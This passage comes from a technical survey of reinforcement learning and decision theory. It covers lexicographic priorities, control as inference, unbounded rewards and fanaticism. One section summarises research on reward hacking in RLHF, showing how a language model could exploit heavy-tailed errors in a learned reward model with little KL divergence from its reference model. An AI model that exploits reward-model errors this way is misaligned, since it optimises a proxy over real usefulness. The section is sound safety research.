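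In the third task, the agent drove a car through a junction with dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for each collision. All the agents collided about as often as one that acted at random, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent optimises the second objective when the first is too difficult. This is not obviously a graceful way for a car to fail, because an agent that cannot tell which actions cause collisions presumably rates all actions as about equally safe and keeps driving towards its destination.

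### Forbidden actions as zero likelihoods

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, bring strict priorities closest to control as inference. Their agent maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its choices, which is the variational objective, so its policy is proportional to exp(Q). For every priority i except the last, they define an indicator:

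c_i(s, a) = 1 if Q_i(s, a) is within ε_i of the best action's value, and 0 otherwise

Here ε_i is the slack. The value function for the whole task is then

Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln c₍ₙ₋₁₎(s, a) + Q_n(s, a)

Since ln 1 = 0, a permitted action keeps its value under the last priority. A forbidden action gets ln 0, or minus infinity. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

π(a | s) ∝ c₁(s, a) × … × c₍ₙ₋₁₎(s, a) × exp(Q_n(s, a))

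Control as inference can express a strict order of goals by giving each higher priority its own optimality variable, with likelihood 1 for permitted actions and 0 for all others. Conditioning on all these variables gives a policy that never takes a forbidden action and chooses among the permitted ones as usual.

Assigning zeros to outcomes makes all plans tie when every plan carries some risk. The indicators avoid this because they compare each action with the best available one. The best action is always within ε of itself, so at least one action remains allowed. The indicators also work under the exact-inference objective because they assign zero to the forbidden action itself, which therefore contributes nothing to the probability of optimality even if the agent gets lucky and avoids an accident. An agent using exact inference would still take excessive risks when pursuing its last priority.

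Q₁ also includes future entropy, so the first priority in this scheme differs slightly from the original one. Suppose one action is worse for safety by 0.5 but leads to a later choice between two equally good actions. That choice can add as much as 0.69 in entropy, so the less safe action can have the higher Q₁. Multiplying the safety reward by a large constant makes this less likely.

### Learning one priority at a time

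The agent first learns each task separately. It then relearns the second task under the restrictions of the first, the third under those of the first two, and so on. It can reuse its old records for this, provided that it drops every recorded step with a forbidden action.

The order of adaptation matters when tasks conflict. Suppose the first task rewards moving left, the second moving right and the third moving up. If the agent learned the first two separately, the actions they permit may not overlap, which leaves no action for the third. After adaptation, the second task ranks only actions that the first permits, so actions remain for the third. According to Rietz and colleagues, Gábor and his co-authors introduced lexicographic reinforcement learning for conflicts like these, using the example of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay.

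Rietz and colleagues prove that learning under the restrictions converges to the optimal policy when there are finitely many actions. For continuous actions, they use neural networks to approximate the values. The agent samples candidate actions, rejects the forbidden ones and weights the others by exp(Q_n).

They tested this on a 20-by-20-unit map where an agent had to reach the top without hitting an arch-shaped obstacle. Combining the two separately learned tasks produced an agent that never hit the arch but sometimes got stuck underneath it, because for the second task it had learned to go straight up as though the arch were not there. After adaptation, the agent drove out from under the arch and around it, and did as well as a conventional path planner.

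Rietz and colleagues compared their agent with five other methods. Three of these learned first to avoid the arch and then to reach the top, and the other two learned both tasks at once. None of the five gave strict priority to avoiding the arch, while their agent had no collisions. Their agent earned less reward on the second task than some of the others because those took the short cut through the arch. One of the five methods replaced the minus infinity with a penalty of 100 for each forbidden action. Each step away from the goal area carried a penalty of 5, so a detour of more than twenty steps was penalized more than one violation.

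The slack had a large effect. With five random seeds for each value, the results fell into three groups:

| Slack | Avoiding the arch | Reaching the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Drove through it | Optimal |

The agent with zero slack was the only one with strict priorities, and it made no progress on the second task. Rietz and colleagues explain that small slacks leave too few actions to choose from. The reward for the first task makes this worse because it includes a penalty for being near the arch that fades with distance but never reaches zero. At a distance of 3, the penalty is still about 0.011. Under a strict order, the agent should therefore always prefer to move a little further from the arch, however far away it already is.

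Rietz and colleagues recommend choosing the slack by inspecting Q₁ in important states and checking which actions a given slack excludes. This is sensible if the designer can recognise a bad action, but the slack has no meaning outside the task because it is in the units of that task's value function.

They also used a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions. The first priority was to keep every joint out of a block of space, with a penalty of 10 whenever one was inside, and the second was to reach a target with the arm's tip, for a bonus of 100. The agent kept out of the block even before adaptation, and afterwards it also did considerably better overall. An agent that added the two value functions moved through the block to shorten its path.

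### Has the order become a single reward?

Rietz and colleagues claim to be the first to show that lexicographic problems can be "scalarized", or turned into problems with one reward. Their reward is

r(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln c₍ₙ₋₁₎(s, a) + r_n(s, a)

This reward is a single number for each state and action, but it is not an exception to Debreu's theorem, because the indicators depend on more than the agent's preferences. Finding c₁ requires Q₁, which depends on the dynamics, the discount factor and which other actions are available. One therefore has to solve the higher-priority tasks before writing down the reward, and a different environment needs a different reward.

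For example, suppose the slack is a 1% risk of an accident and the manager has three plans.

| Plan | Risk of accident | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | £1m |
| B | 0.8% | £2m |
| C | 1.6% | £3m |

The safest plan has no risk, so the filter permits A and B, and the manager chooses B. Suppose a broken pump then makes A impossible. The lowest available risk becomes 0.8%, the filter permits anything up to 1.8%, and the manager chooses C. Nothing about B or C has changed, and the manager was not going to use A anyway. Fixed scores for the plans cannot produce both choices, because B would have to score higher than C in the first case and lower in the second.

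With zero slack, the manager's ranking is consistent, with A first, B second and C third. But a plan's reward still depends on which other plans are available, unlike in an ordinary reward function. Plan B has a reward of minus infinity when A is possible and £2m when A is not.

The construction is still useful because it shows that once the higher priorities are solved for a particular environment, standard methods for a single reward can handle the last one. But the procedure that builds the indicators sets the order of priorities, and one cannot recover that order from the finished reward.

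### Do strict priorities need coin tosses or memory?

In a finite problem with discounting, an agent that has a single reward and can see the current state always has an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the current state, and *deterministic*, meaning that it picks one action in each state. The same policy is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that all of this remains true for lexicographic rewards.

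An agent can apply its priorities in turn. In each state, it keeps only the actions with the highest value for the first priority. This leaves an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions, which it can solve for the second priority, and so on. After the last priority, it can take any of the remaining actions.

Their theorem assumes that every priority has a discount factor below 1. This excludes their own Safety First model, which does not discount the probability of safety, so an accident next year is as bad as one today. If profits are discounted, though, the same argument works in a finite problem. The agent keeps only the actions that preserve the lowest achievable risk, then chooses among them to maximise profit.

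Constrained decision processes, which maximise one reward while keeping the expected value of another within a fixed limit, differ in that the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose the manager may accept a risk of at most 1%. A cautious plan has no risk and earns nothing, while a bold one has a 2% risk and earns £2m. The best policy is to toss a coin between them, for a risk of exactly 1% and an average profit of £1m. Without randomising, the manager would have to choose the cautious plan and earn nothing.

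The best choice can also depend on where the agent might have started. Suppose the manager is equally likely to be assigned to this plant or to another that has no risk and no decisions. If the limit applies to the average over both, the manager can choose the bold plan every time, because its 2% risk averages to 1% across the two plants. The optimal policy at the first plant has changed, even though the plant itself is the same as before.

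According to Shakerinava and colleagues, the difference is that lexicographic preferences violate only the continuity axiom, while constraints also violate independence. In the example, the bold plan breaks the limit, so it is worse than the cautious one. By independence, a coin toss between the two plans should then be worse than choosing the cautious plan for certain, but under the constraint the coin toss is better.

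If the risk limit is zero and some plan has no risk, the constrained and lexicographic solutions are the same. If every plan has some risk, no plan meets that limit, but the lexicographic agent can still choose the safest one.

### Thresholds and slack

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) seem to contradict this theorem in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. They state that the Bellman equation, which Q-learning relies on, does not hold for lexicographic decision processes. In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards.

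The two papers use "lexicographic" for different problems. In the version that Tercan and Prabhu study, every priority except the last has a threshold, and improvement beyond the threshold does not count. Their example is a traveller who needs to arrive within 30 minutes. Suppose the traveller's second priority is to save money, and they must cross a river by a toll bridge that takes 10 minutes or a free bridge that takes 20. If they reach the river after 5 minutes, they should take the free bridge and arrive after 25. If they reach it after 15 minutes, they should pay the toll, because the free bridge would make them arrive after 35. The best action depends on how long the traveller has already taken, so a value function based only on location cannot represent it.

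Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem assumes that past events do not affect preferences about the future, and a threshold on the whole journey violates this assumption. Without the threshold, a courier who puts speed first takes the toll bridge in both cases, and the Bellman equation holds.

Including the elapsed time in the state would solve this courier's problem, but it would not help with a threshold on an expected value, such as a risk of at most 1%. That threshold acts as a constraint, and the manager would again do best by tossing a coin.

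Tercan and Prabhu contrast thresholds with slack, as when a traveller accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest. Slack on the whole journey has the same problem as a threshold, since a traveller who has used up the allowance must hurry. Skalse and colleagues' filter avoids this by applying slack to each action separately. The policy stays simple and needs no memory, but the losses can add up to τ/(1 − γ). Limiting the total loss instead may require an agent that has memory or randomises its actions.

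The distinction also helps reconcile two conflicting accounts of the 1998 algorithm. Skalse and colleagues describe it as their own filter with zero slack, while Tercan and Prabhu say that it caps each value at a threshold. The descriptions agree if every threshold is higher than any value the agent can achieve, because then no value is capped.

For problems with thresholds, Tercan and Prabhu propose a policy-gradient method that does not rely on the Bellman equation. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, adjusting the direction of the update to protect more important objectives. But if the policy's only input is the courier's location, it still cannot choose a bridge based on the time already spent.

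They also point out that if a single policy can meet all the thresholds, their order makes no difference and the problem is an ordinary constrained problem. Otherwise, one can add the thresholds in order of importance until no policy meets them all, which requires solving at most one constrained problem per threshold.

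## Can a reward with no upper limit be written as a probability?

Suppose a charity's reward is n, the number of lives it saves, with no upper limit. The optimality likelihood cannot be exp(n), because exp(n) exceeds 1 whenever the charity saves at least one life. The distribution C cannot be proportional to exp(n) either, because the weights 1, e, e² and so on have no finite sum.

### Subtracting the maximum

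If the charity can save at most 100 lives, a likelihood of exp(n − 100) works. Saving 100 lives is then certain to count as optimal, saving 99 has a probability of 0.37, and saving nobody has one of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, write this repair in general form:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp((r(s, a) − c) / α)

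Here c is the largest reward and α is the temperature, 1/β. The subtraction divides every likelihood by the same factor, which cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior, so the agent's plans don't change if all trajectories have equal length. If some end early, subtracting c at every step takes 10c from a ten-step trajectory but only 2c from a two-step one, which gives the agent a reason to stop early. Padding the short trajectories with zero-reward steps before the subtraction removes this problem.

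The agent doesn't need to know the constant. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa note that the largest possible long-run value is generally unknown, and they rescale their learning rule so that the constant cancels, leaving only the difference between the value of an action and the value of the state. But the derivation assumes the constant exists. An upper bound is enough, even if no outcome reaches it. For example, the rewards 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, … have no largest value, but subtracting 1 makes them all negative. The charity's reward has no upper bound, so whatever c is, saving c + 1 lives has a "probability" above 1.

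### How many outcomes can be good?

C needs no separate subtraction, because dividing by the sum of the weights has the same effect. However, this sum must be finite, which limits how many outcomes can have a high log-preference. Suppose N outcomes each have a log-preference above −t. Each has a probability above exp(−t), so their total probability is above N × exp(−t). This total cannot exceed 1, so N is less than exp(t). For example, at most 148 outcomes can have a log-preference above −5.

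With finitely many outcomes, this bound does not restrict the agent's preferences. A thousand equally good outcomes each have a log-preference of −6.9, but only differences between log-preferences affect choices, and here there are none. With infinitely many outcomes, the bound does restrict preferences, because only finitely many outcomes can lie above any given level. There is therefore always a best outcome, and utility has no lower limit. The charity's preferences don't fit, because they have a worst outcome (saving nobody) and no best one. But an agency that wants to minimise the number of deaths, d, can set C(d) ∝ exp(−d), which gives zero deaths a probability of 63%.

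The bound also determines how fast utility must fall. The kth best outcome has a probability of at most 1/k, so its log-preference is at most −log k. If the kth best outcome has a reward of −log k, the weights at β = 1 are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum is infinite. The sum is finite at any β above 1.

C also cannot represent some goals whose reward has an upper limit. Suppose the charity doesn't care how many lives it saves beyond 100, so its reward is n up to 100 and stays at 100 after that. Control as inference can represent this goal by subtracting 100 from the reward, but C cannot, because infinitely many outcomes would share the highest probability.

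### Densities depend on the scale

When outcomes are continuous, C has a density instead of a separate probability for each outcome, and a density can exceed 1. If C spreads evenly over one metre of road, its density is 1 per metre, or 1,000 per kilometre. The log-density is 0 in metres and 6.9 in kilometres. Changing units adds the same constant to the log-density of every outcome, so it does not affect choices.

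Stretching some parts of a scale more than others can reverse the apparent preferences. Suppose the charity measures its benefit as y, in thousands of years of healthy life, and also uses a compressed scale z = y/(1 + y), which runs from 0 to 1. On the compressed scale, the density 1/(2√(1 − z)) is a proper probability distribution, and it seems to encode a utility of ½ log(1 + y), which rises without limit as z approaches 1. On the original scale, the same distribution has a density of ½ × (1 + y)^(−3/2), which falls as y grows, so more healthy life now looks worse.

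Changing the scale alters expected surprise and entropy by equal amounts, so expected free energy stays the same and the agent makes the same choices. However, how much of its behaviour is attributed to utility and how much to entropy depends on the scale. If the agent measures benefits only to the nearest year, each reading has an ordinary probability and the counting bound applies again.

### Weights instead of likelihoods

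The posterior in control as inference multiplies the prior probability of each trajectory by exp(R). We can keep this formula and stop requiring exp(R) to be a probability. Let a(x) be the *base measure*, here a reference distribution over outcomes, such as the one that results if the agent acts at random. The new distribution is

p\*(x) = a(x) × exp(r(x)/α) / Z, where Z = E[exp(r/α)] under a

The only condition is that Z is finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that Z is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes or the reward has an upper bound. For an unbounded reward, whether Z is finite depends on how quickly high rewards become improbable under the base measure.

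| Base measure | Reward | Z | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 10 | n | exp(10 × (e^(1/α) − 1)) | Poisson, mean 10 × e^(1/α) |
| Standard normal | x | exp(1/(2α²)) | Normal, mean 1/α, variance 1 |
| Standard normal | x² | 1/√(1 − 2/α) if α > 2, otherwise infinite | Normal, mean 0, variance α/(α − 2) |
| Standard normal | x⁴ | Infinite for every α | None |

The first row lets the charity value every life equally. Suppose the number of lives it would save by choosing projects at random follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 10. With α = 1, the new distribution has a mean of about 27.

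In the third row, the normal density is proportional to exp(−x²/2) and the weight is exp(x²/α). Their product is a normal density with a variance of 2 at α = 4 and 21 at α = 2.1. At α = 2, the factors cancel and the result is flat over the whole number line, so it is not a distribution.

When an agent learns that O = 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each outcome x by p(O = 1 | x)/p(O = 1), which is at most 1/p(O = 1). The charity's weights multiply the probability of saving n lives by exp(n/α)/Z, which has no upper limit as n grows. So the charity could not reach this posterior by conditioning on any yes/no observation with a positive probability.

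The charity can only approach the posterior through a series of such observations. Suppose it caps its reward at c, subtracts c from the capped reward and conditions on O = 1. As c increases, the probability of O = 1 falls to zero. The posterior converges to p\* if Z is finite. If Z is infinite, the posterior doesn't converge to any distribution, because the probability of every bounded range of rewards falls to zero.

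### What the agent maximises

Weighting by exp(r/α) is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Suppose an agent can choose any distribution π over outcomes but pays a penalty for departing from a. From the definition of p\*,

KL(π || p\*) = KL(π || a) − E[r]/α + log Z

where E[r] is the expected reward under π. Multiplying by α and rearranging gives

E[r] − α KL(π || a) = α log Z − α KL(π || p\*)

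The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π = p\*. The left-hand side is therefore highest at p\*, and

max over π of E[r] − α KL(π || a) = α log E[exp(r/α)]

where the expectation on the right is under a. With α = 1, the charity's expected reward is 27.2 lives and its penalty is 10, so its score is 17.2, which equals log Z.

The right-hand side has the same form as the exact-inference objective, but here the agent chooses the distribution of outcomes directly, so there are no chance events for it to be optimistic about. Dymetman derives the result from a single identity for divergences, without calculus. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), a paper on safe learning with continuous actions, uses the same derivation and describes a finite Z as the standard condition for it.

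If Z is infinite, the score has no upper limit, so every policy is worse than some other policy. To prove this, cap the reward at c. The best score for the capped reward is α log E[exp(min(r, c)/α)], which grows without limit as c does, and the policy that achieves it scores at least as high on the uncapped reward. In the x² example with α = 2, a normal distribution with variance v scores 1 + log v, so the agent can always do better by increasing v. At α = 4, the score is 2 − v + 2 log v, which is highest at v = 2.

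### Heavy tails

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method for training language models, uses a penalty for departing from a reference. People compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical reward. The developers then train the language model to maximise this reward while staying close to its earlier version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that most implementations in 2026 use the KL divergence for this penalty. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in the learned reward, for example by producing nonsense that scores well.

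*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail if the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With such a reward, Z is infinite at every temperature, and the agent can reach any average reward, however high, with almost no divergence from the reference. This is worse than the x² example, where a higher score required moving ever further from the reference.

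Suppose the reference policy has a 1/t² chance of getting a reward above t, for every t above 1, so its average reward is 2. For some chosen t, a new policy gets a reward above t with probability 100/t, and otherwise behaves as the reference policy does when its reward is below t.

| t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
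| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 202 | 1.06 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 202 | 0.0017 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001% | 202 | 0.0000024 |

The extreme rewards become larger at the same rate as they become rarer, so the average stays the same. The divergence is roughly the new probability of an extreme reward times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy increased it. That logarithm grows far more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and an average gain of 100 would require a divergence of about 100.

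Kwa and colleagues apply this to a learned reward that is the sum of true usefulness and an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and usefulness is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward but are no more useful than the original model. If errors and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They find a similar result for an agent that conditions on the reward exceeding a threshold, which is how the cross-entropy method defines optimality. As the threshold rises, expected usefulness returns to its original level if the errors' tail is heavy enough and grows without limit if it is light enough.

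They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) with two reward models, and used one of those reward models to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one of the random samples was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these sequences 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so this was not an efficient way to exploit the reward model.

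These tests covered only two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find heavier tails. Their theorem shows that bad policies with almost no divergence exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow. If a model can produce only finitely many texts, the rewards of those texts have a maximum, so Z is finite, though it may still be so large that the penalty hardly restrains the model.

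### Stronger penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence* of some order k above 1:

D_k(π || a) = log E[(π/a)^k] / (k − 1)

where the expectation is under a. As k approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A higher k penalises a policy more for making a rare outcome much more probable. With a fixed limit on the divergence, the best policy usually weights each outcome by (r − h)^(1/(k − 1)) when r exceeds a threshold h, and by zero otherwise. For k = 2, the weight grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially.

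Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps the average reward bounded if the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy-tailed rewards but not power laws such as 1/t². The restriction comes from their method of proof. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, also bounds the average reward for power laws, as long as the average of |r|^(k/(k − 1)) under the reference is finite. For k = 2, the variance must be finite. It is infinite in the example above, but k = 3 only requires the average of |r|^1.5 to be finite, and it is.

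The theorem covers a fixed limit on divergence, but a penalty on divergence behaves differently. Suppose a policy imitates the reference but keeps only outcomes with a reward above t. Its divergence from the reference is −log P(r > t) at every order, including KL. For a heavy-tailed reward, this grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so reward minus α times the divergence again has no maximum. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ² = E[(π/a)²] − 1, fixes this by not taking the logarithm. A policy's average reward exceeds the reference's by at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference, so with a penalty of αχ², the net gain can never exceed the variance divided by 4α.

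In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a Rényi penalty instead of a fixed limit. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, and measured its progress with a larger one. To make the tails heavier, they raised the size of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. The larger model's score rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty and the higher powers. It generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

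The larger reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. The comparison also used the same penalty weight throughout, and the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so some of the benefit may come from a larger penalty. But raising scores to a power does not change the ranking of the answers, so the collapse under KL depended on the distances between scores.

### Squashing the reward

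One can also make an unbounded reward bounded by applying an increasing function with an upper limit. The charity could replace n with

u(n) = −100 / (100 + n)

Here u rises from −1, when the charity saves nobody, towards 0 as it saves more lives, so exp(u) is always a valid likelihood and saving more lives is always better. But the charity's attitude to risk has changed. The table compares certain and uncertain rescues under the variational objective, where a failed gamble saves nobody.

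| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected u |
|---|---|---|
| Save 100 for certain | 100 | −0.5 |
| 50% chance of saving 1,000 | 500 | −0.545 |
| 50% chance of saving 1 million | 500,000 | −0.50005 |

A 50% chance of a prize, however large, is never better than 100 lives for certain, because the failure alone contributes −0.5. Under the exact-inference objective, which is more favourable to risk, the charity prefers the gamble once the prize reaches 495 lives.

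The charity's choice also depends on how many lives it has already saved. If it counts 1,000 lives saved in earlier years, its options are a total of 1,100 lives for certain or an equal chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The expected values of u are −0.083 and −0.069, so the charity now takes the gamble, although the rescue is the same.

Using a logistic curve for the likelihood also squashes the reward. Under the variational objective, the first five lives are then worth about 100 times as much as the next five.

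Kwa and colleagues point out that the harm from squashing a reward depends on what the reward represents. Clipping helps when extreme rewards are errors but changes the goal when they are real. Researchers who train agents on Atari games clip every change in score to between −1 and 1, usually without ill effects. A trading program trained on clipped profits, however, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

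Squashing doesn't help C when there are infinitely many outcomes. Since u never falls below −1, every number of lives would have a weight of at least exp(−1), so the infinitely many weights would have no finite sum.

### Utility as a probability

Squashing keeps the exponential and changes the reward. Gregory Cooper proposed a different encoding in 1988, so that programs for probabilistic inference could also make decisions. It sets the probability of success equal to the utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

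p(O = 1 | x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

The overall probability of success is then the expected utility on the same scale, so exact inference ranks gambles as expected utility theory does. For the courier, the probability of success is 1 for arriving on time, 0.75 for arriving one hour late, and 0 for arriving four hours late. The bridge succeeds with probability 0.75 and the ferry with probability 0.5, so the courier takes the bridge, whereas exact inference with exp(r) favored the ferry.

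The linear encoding lacks two advantages of the exponential encoding. Multiplying its probabilities across steps does not add the rewards, so it needs a single optimality variable for the whole trajectory. It also requires utility to have both a lower and an upper bound. If a courier's utility falls without limit as a delivery gets later, no linear encoding exists, but exp(r) still works.

In 1996, Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi gave a related interpretation, in which an agent compares gambles by their probability of doing at least as well as an independent random benchmark. Suppose the charity has a target but does not know exactly what it is. If the target is at most n with probability n/(100 + n), then saving n lives meets it with that probability, which equals the squashed utility plus 1. Saving 100 lives for certain therefore has a 50% chance of meeting the target. A 50% chance of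 saving any number of lives must do worse, because the charity saves no one half the time and might still miss the target otherwise.

Any increasing utility that runs from 0 to 1 can be the cumulative distribution function of a random target, provided it meets a technical condition at jumps. To value every life equally, the charity would need a target equally likely to be any number from zero to infinity, and no such distribution exists. If the target is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to a million, each of the first million lives adds the same value and further lives add none.

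### The probability that an action is optimal

All the encodings so far calculate a probability from the size of the reward. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) instead defines O = 1 to mean that the action is optimal in the agent's actual environment. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so the probability of O = 1 is an ordinary belief, and it can't exceed 1 however large the rewards are.

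Weighting actions by exp(reward) can give very different results from weighting them by their probability of being optimal. In one problem with many actions, the first always pays 1. The second either always pays 2 or always pays −2, and the agent considers the two equally likely. All the others pay slightly less than 1. The second action has a 50% chance of being the best, but its expected reward is 0. With 100 actions and β = 1, an agent that weights actions by exp(β × expected reward) picks it only about 0.4% of the time, so it may take hundreds of attempts to discover what the action pays. *Thompson sampling*, an old method that picks each action with the probability that it is optimal, tries the second action half the time.

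Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, extend the definition to several steps, so that O = 1 for a state and action means that the optimal policy reaches that state and takes that action there. They illustrate it with a chain of L states. At each state except the last, the agent can leave with zero reward or continue with a small negative reward. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability.

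If the agent considers only whether an action is optimal in its current state, it leaves with probability ½ in each state, so it needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end. Under the paper's definition, the agent also assumes that its earlier actions were optimal. Continuing from the first state is optimal only if the last state gives a reward of 1, so an agent that has continued once will continue to the end. It therefore needs two attempts on average.

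This definition needs only a ranking of policies with at least one best policy in each possible environment. It therefore works for a reward with no upper limit and for strict priorities. If the plant manager knows the risks, the careful plan is optimal with probability 1, and the manager doesn't need to combine safety and profit into a single number. But if the charity could save any number of lives by naming it, no choice would be optimal, and O would equal 0 for every choice.

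Somebody has to work out the best policy for every possible environment, using a reward or a ranking that the encoding's probabilities do not contain. Tarbouriech and colleagues find the exact calculation intractable in most cases and derive an approximation. Its simplest version assumes that the agent's uncertainty about each reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, so the size of extreme rewards matters again in practice.

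The probability of being optimal also does not reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose a charity must choose between two programmes. Programme A saves 10 lives. Programme B saves 9 with probability 90% and a million with probability 10%, depending on facts the charity does not know. A is optimal with probability 90%, although B saves about 100,000 lives on average. If the charity chooses repeatedly using Thompson sampling, it will try B after about ten rounds and learn how many lives B saves. If it can choose only once and picks the action most likely to be optimal, it will choose A, even if B might save a billion lives instead of a million.

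## Does a cap on good outcomes alone prevent fanaticism?

Both encodings limit how good an outcome can be, but not how bad, because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Many economists separately want a cap on utility because, without one, an agent may give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something far better. A cap prevents this, but a cap alone doesn't stop tiny chances of something far worse from dominating the agent's choices.

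### What fanaticism means

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines *fanaticism* as the following claim:

for any probability ε > 0 and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise 0, is better than v for certain

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. The example doesn't depend on infinity, because a fanatical donor will choose the research for some large enough finite number of lives, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

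An agent that maximises expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit, because however small the probability ε is, an ε chance of getting 2v/ε has twice the expected value of getting v for certain. In the St Petersburg game, for example, someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, and saves 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. The agent should therefore prefer the game to saving a billion lives for certain, even though the game has a 75% chance of saving at most four.

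In Pascal's mugging, a swindler exploits this. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous number of happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 version, the mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless he gets five dollars.

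Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls Wilkinson's claim about gains *positive fanaticism* and its counterpart for losses *negative fanaticism*. Negative fanaticism is the claim that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, suffering that loss for certain is better than facing a large enough finite loss with that probability. Russell calls it natural, though not logically inevitable, that the two go together.

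### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but with a probability below 1 in 10²¹.

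A theory that ranks such gambles has to accept at least one of these claims:

- *Timidity*: sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Recklessness*: any sure payoff is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some finite payoff. This is nearly the same as positive fanaticism.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

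If timidity is false, a chain of swaps, each an improvement, can lead from a certain payoff to a gamble with any chance of paying out above zero, however small. If betterness is also transitive, that gamble is better than the certain payoff, which is recklessness. Under expected utility theory, an agent is timid if its utility has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. For losses, an agent is negatively timid if its utility has a lower limit and negatively reckless if it doesn't.

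A ceiling on utility has odd consequences even at ordinary probabilities. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, two options depend on a fair coin toss. Option A gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years already brings utility close enough to its ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery in B outweighs the extra happy years.

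Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of people's lives, theories with bounded utility recommend gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose an agent can either give everyone a benefit of 10 for certain or toss one coin that gives everyone 22 or nothing. The coin toss gives each person a higher expected benefit, 11, but an agent whose utility levels off as the total benefit grows may still choose the certain 10.

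### Distant galaxies and ancient history

Two further arguments for fanaticism rely on events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options for creating happy lives in our galaxy. Option X creates N lives with probability p. Option Y creates n lives with probability q, where n is a trillion times smaller than N and q is a trillion times smaller than p. X is plainly better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy will contain n happy lives in exactly the cases where X would succeed.

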